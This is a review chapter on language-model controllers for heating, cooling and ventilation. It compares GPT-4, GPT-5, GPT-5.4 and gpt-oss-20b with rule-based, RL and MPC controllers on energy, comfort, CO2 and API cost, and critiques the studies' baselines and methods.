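In 2023 Song, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-Trained Large Language Models for Industrial Control*, used BEAR to simulate a medium-sized office in International Falls, Minnesota, and had GPT-4 run it for ten days in hourly steps. They scored each controller with a reward:

reward = (1 − average valve opening) + α × (1 − average of (T − 22)² ÷ 22)

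T is a room's temperature in °C, and α sets how much comfort counts relative to energy. If every room is 1 °C away from 22 °C, the comfort part of the reward falls by only 0.045α. At 3 °C away, it falls by 0.41α, about nine times as much for three times the error.

GPT-4 scored an average of 1.23 over five runs when its prompt contained its last four commands and their results. An RL controller trained on this building for 100 million steps, about 11,000 simulated years, averaged 1.21. The two performed about equally well, since the difference is equivalent to two percentage points of valve opening and is smaller than the standard deviation between the RL controller's runs (0.04). An MPC controller that knew the true outdoor temperature for the next ten hours scored 1.35.

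It is impressive that a model with no training on the building matched one with extensive training, though its performance depended heavily on the prompt. Ordinary software added a comment to each past command, identifying which rooms had ended up too warm or too cold and whether to raise or lower their valves. In a version of the prompt that also contained examples from other buildings, removing these comments cut the reward from 1.16 to 0.99. When GPT-4 wrote its own comments instead, the reward fell to 0.59.

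The integral term of a PI loop raises a command for as long as a room stays too cold, so a PI loop would have been the obvious baseline for GPT-4. The experiment compared GPT-4 only with the RL controller, the MPC controller and two random policies. It shows that GPT-4 could follow written feedback well, but not whether GPT-4 would have beaten an ordinary thermostat.

Expert examples helped less than expected. Song and colleagues gave GPT-4 examples of readings and commands recorded from RL controllers trained on other buildings and in other climates. When these were its only examples, GPT-4 scored rewards of 0.51 to 0.92, compared with 1.01 with no examples. The researchers' explanation is that the right valve opening in one building is wrong in another. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why adding examples from the same building and climate to GPT-4's recent history gave 1.09, which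 was worse than the 1.16 it scored with examples from elsewhere.

The researchers also tested one disturbance, random errors in the outdoor temperature with a standard deviation of 2 °C. GPT-4's reward fell from 1.16 to 1.15, while the RL controller's fell from 1.21 to 1.07. This is probably because GPT-4 reacted mostly to room temperatures, which the errors did not directly affect, whereas the RL controller had learned a precise response to the outdoor reading.

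Ahn, Kim and colleagues published a study of ChatGPT in a similar role the same year. The two papers showed that a language model could turn a written description of a building into workable commands, and researchers have since mostly studied what else to include in the prompt.

### Research papers in the prompt

DARLIN, which Ko and Jain published in 2025, uses retrieval-augmented generation to give the model written expertise. Software searches a collection of HVAC literature for passages related to the building's current state and adds them to the prompt. The model then returns cooling setpoints for a multi-zone office, with a readable reason for each. Neubauer and colleagues report that DARLIN saved energy in simulation, where its setpoints took effect without human approval. They list the uncertainty of its outputs as the main limitation.

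*ThermoLLM* (Bhatt, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable independent comparison. The researchers could not obtain DARLIN's code, so they built their own version around 200 research papers. It converts the ten most recent building states into a vector, a list of numbers that represents their content, and finds the three passages with the closest vectors. In a simulated New York office, this version left people uncomfortable in 21% of occupied samples. The same language model, given a table of the last ten steps and no papers, left them uncomfortable in 16% and used almost the same energy.

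Bhatt and colleagues' reconstruction of DARLIN may be weaker than the original, because it searches only papers, while they describe the original as also retrieving a building's past operating patterns. Still, its result agrees with GPT-4's in BEAR, where recent history helped more than expertise from elsewhere. Papers can explain why rooms with big windows overheat, but they don't contain the rate at which a particular south-facing room is warming now. The matching method is another weakness, since a passage that resembles a list of sensor readings may not contain advice that applies to them.

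Liu and co-workers' Co-LLM, the hospital chiller controller that needs about two seconds per step, also uses retrieved operating knowledge to improve its control policy. According to Neubauer and colleagues, it used 1.9% less energy than an expert policy. Liu and co-workers call their work a field study, but their methods section describes a simulation calibrated to the hospital's plant. Calibration makes the comparison more realistic, and running both policies in the same simulation cancels some of its errors. It doesn't cancel errors that favour one way of running the chillers, such as a slightly wrong part-load efficiency, and one of those could produce a 1.9% gain. However, the expert policy is a stronger baseline than most of these studies use, and a real 1.9% saving would be worth having in a hospital that cools all year.

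### ThermoLLM: a map of the building and a short memory

ThermoLLM, built by Bhatt and colleagues, gives GPT-5.4 a description of how the building fits together. The test building is a single-floor office simulated in EnergyPlus, with four zones along the outside walls and one in the core. Every 15 minutes the model chooses a heating setpoint and a cooling setpoint for each zone. Local controls heat a zone when its temperature falls below the heating setpoint and cool it when its temperature rises above the cooling setpoint.

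The description is a knowledge graph, a set of items joined by labelled links. A link might record that an air-flow unit feeds zone 2, or that a thermostat controls it. The labels come from Brick, a standard vocabulary for building equipment, and a Python program generates the graph from the EnergyPlus file. At each step, software selects the items directly linked to each zone and the equipment that all the zones share, so the model never has to read the entire graph.

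The prompt also includes the current readings and a table of zone temperatures, occupancy, weather, past setpoints and power use over the last ten steps, or two and a half hours. A note explains that the latest power reading results from the previous command, so that the model doesn't attribute it to its new setpoints. For the first ten steps the history is incomplete, so the model works from only the current readings and general instructions.

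A history of two and a half hours can show that a room's temperature is drifting, but it gives little information about how much heat the building has stored, because the walls respond more slowly than the air.

The software clips heating setpoints to between 12 and 23.25 °C and cooling setpoints to between 23.25 and 30 °C, then returns the applied values to the model. These ranges prevent heating and cooling from working against each other in a zone. They also allow a heating setpoint of 12 °C in an occupied room, so comfort depends on the model's choices.

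Bhatt and colleagues compared eight controllers over three January days in New York. They counted an occupied sample as a violation if its PMV was below −0.5 or above +0.5.

| Controller | HVAC energy (kWh) | Occupied samples outside the comfort range |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 255.70 | 28.91% |
| Q-learning (a simple form of RL) | 304.96 | 28.39% |
| PPO (a more advanced form of RL) | 342.49 | 12.50% |
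| MPC | 294.67 | 18.49% |
| GPT-5.4 with written rules of thumb | 249.13 | 26.82% |
| GPT-5.4 with retrieved papers (rebuilt DARLIN) | 256.45 | 21.09% |
| GPT-5.4 with recent history | 255.09 | 16.41% |
| ThermoLLM (history and building graph) | 271.75 | 4.95% |

ThermoLLM had by far the fewest violations. It used 21% less energy than PPO and 8% less than MPC, but 6% more than the fixed rules. GPT-5.4 with rules of thumb used 2.6% less than the fixed rules, but was nearly as uncomfortable. In this test, the language models mainly improved comfort and saved little or no energy compared with the fixed rules.

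### How much of the gain is real?

The sample is small. All eight percentages are whole multiples of 1/384, which suggests that the researchers counted 384 occupied quarter-hours across the five rooms, or 96 room-hours. If so, ThermoLLM had 19 violations, the history-only version 63 and the fixed rules 111. If all five rooms started one morning too cold and took an hour to warm up, that would add 20 violations.

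Language models' results also vary from run to run. In BEAR, the standard deviation of GPT-4's reward over five runs was 0.01 with four recent commands in the prompt, 0.08 with no examples and 0.32 when it wrote its own comments. Consistency therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a prompt that works well on average can still have bad runs. Neubauer and colleagues conclude from inconsistencies in other HVAC tasks that single runs systematically overestimate reliability. Providers can also update a hosted model without notice, so the same prompt may perform differently a few months later. A building owner would need to see a gap of 44 quarter-hours over three days repeated several times, preferably in different weeks, before relying on it.

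It is also unclear what the building graph contributed. Adding it to the history cut violations by 70% and raised energy use by 6.5%, about as much as keeping the rooms one degree warmer would. When it is 0 °C outside, keeping a room at 21 °C instead of 20 °C raises its heat loss by 5%, and its heating energy by slightly more, because people and computers supply part of the heat. The graph may have helped the model heat the right rooms at the right time, as the researchers argue, or a longer prompt about thermal behaviour may simply have led it to choose warmer setpoints. Testing a version with only the history and an instruction to keep the rooms one degree warmer would distinguish between these explanations.

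The fixed rules were easy to beat. They heated occupied zones to 20 °C and let empty ones fall towards 12 °C. For someone sitting in winter office clothes, 20 °C corresponds to a PMV of roughly −0.5, which is the edge of the range the study used to judge the rules. The rules also had no warm-up period, so a zone that had cooled overnight began to heat only when somebody was in it. The standard sequences in ASHRAE's Guideline 36 include a warm-up mode, and raising one setpoint to 21 °C takes seconds. Either change would probably have removed many of the 111 violations, though it would have used somewhat more energy. ThermoLLM needs to beat rules tuned in this way.

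MPC and the two RL controllers also had handicaps. Their cost functions penalised temperatures outside 20 to 23.5 °C, while the final comparison used PMV, so they were not rewarded for keeping a room at 22 °C instead of 20 °C. The MPC controller planned four hours ahead, which meant choosing 160 numbers (16 steps of ten setpoints), but it considered only 75 candidate plans each time. This very sparse search may explain why it used more energy than the fixed rules and still left people uncomfortable in 18% of samples.

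The summary score also depends on how badly the other controllers perform. The researchers rescale energy and violations so that the best controller on each measure gets 0 and the worst gets 1, then take a weighted average, with lower scores better. With a weight of 0.6 on energy, ThermoLLM scores 0.15 and the history-only version 0.23. Without the two RL controllers, which used the most energy, the same formula gives ThermoLLM 0.30 and the history-only version 0.27, reversing their order. The kilowatt-hours and violation rates are therefore a better basis for judgement than the score.

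ThermoLLM's comparison of its four GPT-5.4 versions is fairer than its comparison with the older methods, because the four versions share the same model, building and checks. The results support giving a model the building's recent behaviour, and they make the graph look promising. They are much weaker evidence that a language model controls an office better than a competent engineer's schedule does.

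### The cost of asking every fifteen minutes

A control loop that queries a model every 15 minutes needs 96 replies a day, and the provider charges for each one. Neubauer and colleagues found these API costs reported in only five of the 66 studies they reviewed. The closest example to this use is Liang and co-workers' MPC adviser, which cost 1.3 to 3.2 cents a call.

At those prices, the 288 calls in the three-day New York test would cost $3.70 to $9.20. The value of the energy depends on what the test is compared with. The figures below assume all of it is electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

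| ThermoLLM compared with | Energy saved over three days | Value |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 71 kWh | $14.10 |
| MPC | 23 kWh | $4.60 |
| Fixed rules | −16 kWh | −$3.20 |

Compared with PPO, the language model saves enough electricity to cover the cost of its calls. Compared with MPC, it may or may not. Compared with the fixed rules, it uses more electricity, so the owner pays for that as well as the calls. In return the owner gets more comfort, which can be worth far more than a few dollars in an office full of salaried people, but that is a separate benefit from saving energy.

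The break-even point depends mostly on the size of the building. At 2 cents a call, the model costs $1.92 a day, the price of 9.6 kWh. The simulated office used about 91 kWh a day, so the model would have to save more than 10% of that to pay for itself. A building that used ten times as much energy with the same number of zones would need to save only 1%. Calling the model once an hour instead of every 15 minutes would cut its cost by three quarters but make corrections slower.

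These estimates could be far too high or too low. A prompt with a building graph and ten rows of history may be longer than Liang's, and long reasoning adds to the charge. Prices have also fallen quickly and differ by more than a factor of ten between providers and models. The value of a saved kilowatt-hour also varies, nearly doubling at the summer peak under a tariff like SMUD's. Neither the BEAR study nor the ThermoLLM test priced electricity by the hour. Both controllers were designed to save energy regardless of the hour, so their results are little evidence of how well a model would shift cooling away from a price peak.

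### What the simulators leave out

Neubauer and colleagues observe that simulated control studies do not test behaviour under real disturbances, network delays, operator interventions or equipment faults. Each weakens an assumption in the experiments above.

ThermoLLM's graph comes from the same file that defines the simulated building, so every link in it is correct. In a working building, the equivalent information is in old drawings and in point names that each manufacturer chose for itself. Language models can help sort these out, and the review reports 92 to 98% accuracy for one system that labelled data points in three real buildings and one synthetic one. But accuracy drops with complicated equipment, and the spatial links ThermoLLM relies on are the hardest to recover, so the review recommends that a person check them. An error in these links, such as attaching a thermostat to the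 wrong room, could well make the graph worse than having none.

Simulated equipment also responds to every command. A real heating valve can stick, and then raising the setpoint changes nothing. The history table would show a cold room that fails to respond, and a good model might work out why, or it might keep raising the setpoint. The tests in New York and International Falls had no stuck valves, so they don't show which is more likely. The models also received exact sensor readings, apart from the noise that Song and colleagues added to the outdoor temperature, and no reading was missing or hours old.

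People play a very limited part in these simulations. The New York test used real occupancy records, which are better than an invented nine-to-five schedule, but the occupants only arrive, give off heat and leave. They don't open windows, bring in fan heaters or put a hand over the thermostat, and no operator changes a setpoint after a complaint. In a real building, an operator's change would appear in the model's history as a command it had not given, and the model would have to respect that decision instead of correcting it as an error.

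## Simulated air handling: a model that saved electricity and supplied less fresh air

The controllers in New York and International Falls did not command the outdoor-air damper, and neither test scored the air the rooms received. GPT-5 did command the damper in the simulated Tokyo office. In *Exact Action Values Are Not Enough*, Shioda, Terashima and Nagai (2026) simulated that office under five controllers for three July weekdays and measured electricity and carbon dioxide. A revised version of the paper extended the test to five days (28 July to 1 August 2025) and repeated the GPT-5 run twice. GPT-5 used the least electricity of the five controllers and brought in the least fresh air.

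### The building and its controllers

Each of the four zones is a 250 m³ room with its own heat gains and occupants. Every simulated minute, the emulator calculates how much air the fan pushes through each branch of the ductwork and updates the temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide in each room. The weather comes from the Japan Meteorological Agency's records for Tokyo. The emulator was not calibrated against a real building.

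The controller sends seven commands every five minutes, and the one for the outdoor-air damper sets the share of the supply air that comes from outside. At a share of 0.40, a fan moving 4,000 m³ an hour supplies 1,600 m³ of fresh air an hour. If the fan slows to 3,000 m³ an hour and the damper setting doesn't change, fresh air drops to 1,200 m³ an hour. A controller that slows the fan to save power therefore also cuts ventilation unless it opens the damper further. The emulator limits this loss by treating every zone damper as at least 40% open while the air handler runs and by keeping outdoor air above a minimum flow.

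The baseline was a set of fixed rules based on ASHRAE's Guideline 36, with the 950 ppm carbon dioxide setpoint mentioned earlier. The second was the RL controller, which uses an algorithm called TD3. It had trained in this same emulator on the previous July's weather, so it had already learned from the building's simulated physics, an advantage it would not have in a real building. The third and fourth were GPT-5, in its August 2025 version, and gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model that anyone can download and run. Both received identical prompts and had no practice. The fifth was gpt-oss-20b after the researchers had tried to improve it.

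These results cover the first three days. Temperatures from 25 to 27 °C count as in range, and the percentages are shares of occupied minutes across all zones.

| Controller | Electricity (kWh) | Outdoor air (kg) | Temperature in range | Temperature deviation (°C·h) | CO₂ at or below 1,000 ppm | CO₂ excess (ppm·h) | Peak CO₂ (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 291.94 | 46,712 | 94.83% | 6.40 | 98.53% | 22.85 | 1,021 |
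| RL controller | 278.67 (−4.5%) | 46,872 | 96.31% | 4.15 | 99.97% | 0.17 | 1,007 |
| GPT-5 | 273.84 (−6.2%) | 42,049 | 96.21% | 4.49 | 92.86% | 48.42 | 1,033 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 308.37 (+5.6%) | 51,620 | 87.35% | 7.77 | 94.72% | 125.07 | 1,086 |
| gpt-oss-20b after training | 304.97 (+4.5%) | 50,540 | 87.28% | 7.19 | 93.82% | 190.10 | 1,143 |

Over all five days, the order by electricity use was nearly the same.

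| Controller | Electricity (kWh) | Compared with the rules | CO₂ at or below 1,000 ppm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 417.18 | | 97.29% |
| RL controller | 398.63 | −4.45% | 99.98% |
| GPT-5, first run | 388.23 | −6.94% | 94.95% |
| GPT-5, second run | 386.53 | −7.35% | 93.62% |
| GPT-5, third run | 388.84 | −6.79% | 92.71% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 440.70 | +5.64% | 88.23% |
| gpt-oss-20b after training | 443.64 | +6.34% | 87.53% |

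GPT-5's saving was consistent, with totals that differed by only 2.3 kWh, less than 1%, across three runs. This is reassuring because the previous section relied on single runs. The split between pump and fan varied much more. The pump used between 23.3 and 36.4 kWh and the fan between 35.1 and 47.1 kWh, although together they used about 71 kWh each time. An operator comparing trends from different weeks would see the plant run in visibly different ways under the same prompt.

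### Where the electricity went

Over the first three days, GPT-5 used less electricity than the rules did for the fan (33.3 kWh instead of 52.2) and the chiller (218.8 instead of 227.9), but more for the pump (21.7 instead of 11.9). The net saving was 18 kWh. GPT-5 sent colder air to the rooms and less of it, which is a sensible trade because fan power rises steeply with speed.

The fan used 14.8% less electricity under the RL controller than under the rules, mostly because the controller kept at least one zone damper nearly fully open and slowed the fan as the load fell towards evening. Outdoor-air intake was 0.3% higher, so lower ventilation can't explain any of the saving.

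GPT-5 cut outdoor air intake by 10%. Shioda and colleagues did not separate the effect of that cut from the effect of everything else it did, but it can be roughly estimated. On a humid 33 °C day in Tokyo, a kilogram of outdoor air holds about 25 kJ more heat than a kilogram of indoor air, most of it in water vapour that the coil has to condense. GPT-5 brought in 4,663 kg less outdoor air, which reduces the cooling load by about 32 kWh, or 8 kWh of electricity at the emulator's efficiency. Assuming 20 or 30 kJ instead of 25 gives 6.5 to 10 kWh. Supplying less fresh air therefore probably accounted for between a third and a little over half of GPT-5's saving. At equal ventilation, it would have saved perhaps 3 to 4%, slightly less than the RL controller.

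Holding a room at 1,000 ppm of CO2 instead of 950 ppm takes about 9% less outdoor air, because the excess over the outdoor level rises from 530 to 580 ppm. GPT-5 used 10% less. An engineer could have got much the same saving, and much the same violations, by raising the rules' setpoint from 950 to 1,000 ppm.

### Two limits in one prompt

GPT-5 may have run so close to the limit because of its prompt, under which carbon dioxide in every zone should stay at or below 1,000 ppm and must never exceed 1,050 ppm. The prompt also makes minimising outdoor-air intake a goal separate from saving electricity, both in the standing instructions and with each set of readings.

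GPT-5's behaviour fits those words closely. Over the five days its median reading was 941 ppm, against 853 ppm for the RL controller, and 95% of its readings were at or below 996 ppm. Its three runs peaked at 1,033, 1,026 and 1,022 ppm, all between the two limits. An operator who treated 1,050 ppm as the real limit and aimed for 1,000 ppm would produce similar readings.

The researchers used this prompt in all three runs and did not test its engineering guidance separately, so the effect of the wording is unknown, as is the effect of other guidance such as the cube law for fan power. A room held at 1,000 ppm needs about 17% less fresh air than one held at 900 ppm, so the wording could have affected the energy result more than the model's other decisions did. It could also have had very little effect, because GPT-5 may have run close to the limit for other reasons.

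The RL controller's reward penalises carbon dioxide on a smooth curve centred on 1,000 ppm, so half of the first penalty applies at that level and a little of it applies below. GPT-5's prompt attaches no penalty to 999 ppm. Because of this difference, the comparison is poor evidence that language models generally tend to trade air quality for energy. The study is better evidence that a controller will use whatever leeway its instructions leave. Running the same five days without the 1,050 ppm sentence, and then without the request to minimise outdoor air, would show which part of the prompt was responsible. The researchers report an API cost of $22.45 for a five-day run, so the experiment would be cheap.

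The smaller model did not keep to either limit. In one logged reply, the trained gpt-oss-20b checked its plan against the 1,050 ppm figure and judged it acceptable, yet over three days the level in its rooms peaked at 1,143 ppm. A model may not obey a "never" in its prompt, which is a reason to enforce ventilation limits in ordinary software.

### How bad was the air?

Indoor air quality under GPT-5 was hardly bad by the usual standards. In its first run, CO2 was above 1,000 ppm for about 606 of 12,000 occupied zone-minutes, by an average of 5 ppm. Under the rule-based controller, it was above the limit for about 325 zone-minutes, by an average of 23 ppm. CO2 was over the limit for longer under GPT-5, but the total excess was smaller and the peak was lower. Relative humidity stayed between 40 and 70% for more than 99.8% of the time under every controller.

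Nobody would notice 5 ppm, but the controller's approach could matter more outside the emulator, where readings are not exact. Ordinary carbon dioxide sensors are typically accurate to within about 50 ppm. If one read 50 ppm low, a controller that aimed for 1,000 ppm would hold the room at 1,050 for much of the day, and its logs would show nearly perfect compliance. The 950 ppm setpoint in the rules is there to allow for such errors. Supplying less outdoor air also removes less of the pollutants that carpets and printers give off, which no sensor in this office measured.

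About 63.5% of the rules' carbon dioxide excess for the week came from Friday 1 August, which was cooler and more humid than the first three days of the test and had a different occupancy pattern. The rules overcooled the rooms that day, one of them to 23.18 °C, and temperatures were in range for only 71.25% of the occupied time. Carbon dioxide reached 1,083 ppm, almost entirely because of zone 1. GPT-5 kept every room's temperature in range that day and used 11.1% less electricity than the rules, with carbon dioxide peaking at 1,004 ppm. The RL controller had no violations and used 7.8% less electricity than the rules.

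This counts in favour of the learned controllers, which coped with a change in the weather that the rules were not tuned for. It also exaggerates their advantage, because overcooling wastes electricity and an operator who saw 23 °C in an office in August would retune the controls. Without that Friday, GPT-5 saved 6.27%, but its carbon dioxide compliance was 93.85%, against 98.11% for the rules, and its total excess was larger (52.31 against 45.61 ppm·h). GPT-5 therefore still traded fresh air for energy savings, and its apparent advantage in total excess depends on one bad day for the rules.

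### What a single energy figure leaves out

GPT-5 saved the most electricity, 7%, but the RL controller was better on every measure of temperature and carbon dioxide, and most building owners would probably choose it over GPT-5. Total outdoor air can also be a misleading measure on its own. The untrained gpt-oss-20b brought in 10.5% more outdoor air than the rule-based controller, but carbon dioxide in its rooms still reached 1,086 ppm. It swung the damper between extremes, so the air did not arrive when people needed it.

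A test's scoring also affects what designers build. *Online Identification Can Replace a Floor-Plan Prior on Unseen Buildings* (2026) describes a controller, with a fitted thermal model and a planner, entered in a competition that did not score air quality. For tests on BOPTEST, a public set of simulated buildings whose scoring includes air quality, its designers added a minimum airflow and a carbon dioxide control loop set to 800 ppm, and they give the scoring as the reason. The paper also reports a thermal counterpart to the Tokyo result. In two heating tests, refitting two constants in the building model cut energy use to 68–99% of its previous level but multiplied thermal discomfort by 1.5 to 3.8.

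The energy figure also excludes the cost of the model calls. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 29 kWh that GPT-5 saved in its first run are worth about $5.80, roughly a quarter of what the calls cost. Each call cost 3.7 cents, a little above the range that Liang and co-workers reported for their MPC adviser, and this loop makes 120 calls a day. With a prompt of the same length, an office would need to use about four times as much electricity for a 7% saving to cover the cost of the calls.

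### Training the smaller model

An owner who wants to keep building data on site, or to keep the model version from changing, needs a model that runs locally. The researchers therefore tried to bring gpt-oss-20b closer to the RL controller by reinforcement fine-tuning. The model writes 16 replies to the same set of readings, a program scores the command in each, and the training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely.

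The first candidate for the scoring program was the critic, a second network that TD3 trains along with the RL controller to estimate the total reward that will follow a given command. The critic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond per command. The alternative, which takes almost a second, restores the emulator to the saved moment, applies the command for five minutes, lets the RL controller run the building until 18:00 and adds up the actual reward.

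The researchers compared the two methods on 470 different commands from 30 saved moments. The critic picked the best command at only 7 of the 30 moments, though a random choice would have done so at about two. It ranked pairs of commands from the same moment correctly 69% of the time. Across all the commands, however, its estimates had a correlation of 0.9995 with the true totals.

Both results are true because the correlation mostly measures differences between moments. At 8:20 nearly ten hours of reward are still to come, and at 17:20 only 40 minutes, so a critic that had learned little more than the time of day would score well. Training depends on the much smaller differences between 16 commands for the same moment. Most of the language model's commands were also unlike anything in the critic's training data. About 77% lay further from the RL controller's own behaviour than 95% of a reference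 sample did. This is a useful warning for anyone planning to judge an agent's commands with a learned estimator. The check can be small, as the pilot that led the researchers to reject the critic needed only 160 replies.

They used the slow, exact method instead, but training still failed. Over 200 rounds and 12,800 replies, the average command stayed worse than the RL controller's, and the gap did not narrow. The best of each 16 commands was sometimes better than the RL controller's, but on average it went from 0.014 better in the first third of training to 0.034 worse in the last third. In closed-loop control over five days, the trained model kept temperatures in range 79.84% of the time, compared with 82.96% for the untrained model. It also used slightly more electricity, but that difference is probably noise, since it had used slightly less over the first three days.

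Training worked for the thermal store in the earlier study by Shioda and colleagues because the model already had a workable way of planning. The best of ten untrained replies was already close to optimal, and training mainly made the model compare options, look ahead and check feasibility more consistently. Training did not work in the office because a score can only favour commands that the model has already generated, and 16 replies cover almost none of the possible commands. Even with just ten settings for each of the seven continuous commands, there are ten million combinations.

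The researchers also set out what a score leaves unsaid. The effect of moving one command splits into two parts:

effect on future reward = effect on the next five minutes' reward + (value of each change in the rooms × how the command changes the rooms)

TD3 learns by differentiating its critic, so each update gives it a direction in which to adjust all seven commands. The language model gets one score for the whole reply, so a sound damper setting and a mistaken sentence about the fan receive equal credit. It has to rely on its own knowledge of how a command changes the rooms.

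Other explanations are possible. This was a single run with one random seed and one group of settings. The training moments also came from days that the RL controller had run well, when the 5th-percentile temperature was 25.8 °C. Under gpt-oss-20b's own control it was about 21 °C, so the model trained on much better building conditions than those it later produced.

### Predicting the next five minutes

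The researchers tested the last factor in that equation at 12 saved moments. At each one, they moved the outdoor-air damper, the chilled-water valve and the fan in turn, up and down by a quarter of the control's range, while holding the other six controls still. That made 36 pairs of commands. The emulator gave the true temperatures and carbon dioxide levels after five minutes. The models had to predict both outcomes for every room, and they scored a point if the difference between their two predictions was in the right direction and larger than a small threshold.

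Without written reasoning, GPT-5 was right in 37.2 to 97.7% of cases, depending on the control and the quantity. Its average error was smaller than that of assuming nothing changes, which is the minimum a useful forecast has to beat. The smaller model was right in 0.0 to 2.1% of cases before and after training.

Before training, gpt-oss-20b's errors came mostly from predicting little or no difference, rather than a difference in the wrong direction. Of its 182 errors, 169 were differences too small to count, including 128 exact ties, and only 13 pointed clearly in the wrong direction. In one case, opening the outdoor-air damper from 0.147 to 0.422 lowered a room's carbon dioxide by 63 ppm in five minutes, but the model predicted 970.15 ppm for both settings. When the model reasoned first, its accuracy on the same four effects rose to between 42.1 and 60.3%. Its carbon dioxide forecasts then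 beat the no-change assumption (an average error of 17.4 against 20.0 ppm), but its temperature forecasts still did not. So the small model has some knowledge of the plant, which it can partly reach by reasoning, and it knows more than its near-zero scores suggest. Training didn't consistently improve accuracy with or without reasoning.

Its control logs show how this lack of knowledge affected its control of the rooms. In one reply, with carbon dioxide in zone 1 at exactly 1,000 ppm, it cut the outdoor-air damper from 0.55 to 0.05 because the level was falling slowly, although the open damper was causing the fall. In another, with a room already too warm and the cooling valve fully open, it slowed the fan and wrote "we don't have dynamic model. We'll assume it's okay." Both commands were correctly formatted and within their permitted ranges, so the clipping code did not change them. In the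 09:20 example from the first section, by contrast, GPT-5 forecast room conditions before choosing its command.

No one seems to have published a repeat of this experiment with a newer model. The ThermoLLM test used GPT-5.4, a later model, but it scored only energy and thermal comfort, not carbon dioxide. Newer models will probably predict room conditions better than GPT-5 did, but they may not supply more fresh air. GPT-5 already predicted well enough to exceed the limit by only 5 ppm on average. With the same prompt, a better forecaster might stay closer to 1,000 ppm.

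## Trials in real rooms and on physical test rigs

Researchers can rerun a simulated week with a different controller, but in a real office they have to estimate what another controller would have done on the same day. Sawada and colleagues had this problem when they used GPT-4 to choose heating setpoints in a Yokohama office in early 2024. Their trial is the only field pilot of control in Neubauer and colleagues' review.

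### The office in Yokohama

The office is a single room of 322 m². Seven units heat and cool it, each serving one area and measuring the temperature there. The researchers work for Mitsubishi Electric, which makes heating and cooling equipment, and the Matsuo Institute, a Tokyo AI company. Thirty people took part, and 18.6 were in the office on an average day. The trial ran from 15 January to 9 February and from 26 February to 8 March, about five and a half weeks in total. The outdoor temperature averaged 8.4 °C, so the results apply only to winter.

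The researchers ran the units in three ways. In the baseline, the units ran in automatic mode with a fixed setpoint of 23 °C, the office's standard winter setting. When an area's temperature was 1.5 °C away from the setpoint for three minutes, its unit started heating or cooling. In the text-only version, GPT-4 chose a setpoint for each unit or switched it off.

In the map version, software also drew a floor plan showing estimated temperatures and people's locations. It worked out the locations from the Bluetooth signals of registered devices. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, described the plan in words for GPT-4's prompt. Its descriptions contained small errors about positions and local temperatures, but it identified the warm and cold parts of the room.

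### A decision every two hours

GPT-4 made five decisions a day, one every two hours from 10:00. The researchers chose this interval because the room responded slowly to a new setpoint, so people would not have felt more frequent changes. The model's response time hardly matters at this interval, but someone who reported being cold just after a decision had to wait almost two hours for the next one.

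For each decision, software gave GPT-4 a prompt containing the temperature and setpoint of each area, the outdoor temperature, the sunlight, and the occupants' votes on a scale from −3 (cold) through 0 (comfortable) to +3 (hot). The prompt also listed earlier decisions, each with the room temperature, votes and estimated electricity use two hours later. It did not include electricity prices or carbon dioxide readings, so the trial provides no evidence about shifting heating to cheaper hours or about ventilation.

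The software estimated each unit's electricity use crudely, multiplying 3 kW by the share of the past two hours in which the setpoint was at least 1.5 °C above the room temperature. The rank correlation between estimated and metered use was only 0.21, where 1 would mean that both ranked the days in the same order. Sawada and colleagues treat the positive correlation as support for including the estimate, but a correlation this low supports it only weakly.

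GPT-4's answers also varied between attempts. In a preliminary test, the researchers gave it Song and colleagues' reward formula and four imaginary rooms at 19, 23, 25 and 20 °C, with a cooling target of 22 °C. GPT-4 had to choose how far to open each cooling valve, from 0 (closed) to −100 (fully open). It returned −30, −20, −60 and −20, which would cool the 19 °C room more than the 23 °C room. Only about 30% of attempts ranked the rooms consistently.

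The researchers then added an occupant's comfort rating to the prompt and also asked GPT-4 for advice to the occupants. It returned −10, −30, −50 and −15, which is the right order, but it still cooled two rooms that were already below the target. Because of this result, they included comfort ratings in the main trial.

In the trial, the software queried GPT-4 ten times for each decision and used the most common answer. The prompt limited setpoints to a range such as 18 to 26 °C. A person then checked the settings and entered them by hand.

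### What the trial measured

| Controller | Electricity per day (kWh) | Compared with the baseline | Discomfort score | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 23 °C | 82.40 | | 1.180 | |
| GPT-4, text only | 42.92 | −47.9% | 0.869 | −26.4% |
| GPT-4 with the map | 53.58 | −35.0% | 0.874 | −25.9% |

The discomfort score is the root mean square of the votes, so votes for too hot and too cold both raise it, and strong votes count for more than mild ones. The "26% comfort gain" is a fall of 0.31 in this score, on a voting scale where 1 is one step from comfortable.

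The map version cost $3.62 a day to run, less than the value of the electricity it saved, which would be $5.80 a day at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. This is a better result than in the Tokyo emulator, mostly because GPT-4 made five decisions a day instead of 120. The comparison leaves out the cost of having someone check and enter up to 35 settings a day.

### How much would a lower thermostat have saved?

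The baseline was easy to beat. On 7 March, a text-only day, GPT-4 chose setpoints of 20 to 22 °C in 24 of its 35 decisions (seven units, five times), averaging 20.4 °C. In the other 11 it switched the unit off. The baseline used a fixed setpoint 2.6 °C above that average, all day and in every area.

When it is 8.4 °C outside, lowering a room's temperature from 23 to 20.4 °C cuts its heat loss by 18%. If the rooms followed their setpoints, that would save about 15 kWh a day, more than a third of the 39.5 kWh that GPT-4 saved.

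Automatic mode may have increased the baseline's energy use. At 16:00 on 7 March, the areas were between 23 and 26 °C, although three units were off and the other four had setpoints of 20 °C. People, computers and sunshine were evidently supplying much of the heat. Under the baseline's rule, a unit set to 23 °C starts cooling once its area stays at 24.5 °C for three minutes. The units could therefore have heated the office in the morning and cooled it in the afternoon, and a heating-only setting would have prevented the cooling. The paper does not report how often the units cooled on baseline days.

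The researchers describe this baseline as common but simplistic, and the fixed rules in the ThermoLLM test have the same weakness. A better comparison would have included a second baseline with heating only, a setpoint of about 20.5 °C and a rule that switched off a unit when its area was warm enough. GPT-4 might still have done better, because it could treat a sunny area by the window differently from one in the middle of the room, but nobody has measured how much this helps.

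Controllers without language models have also made large savings over ordinary controls. Sawada and colleagues cite a two-month trial in which Blum and co-workers used model predictive control (MPC) to cut the HVAC energy use of a real office building by 40%.

### Weather, order and the number of days

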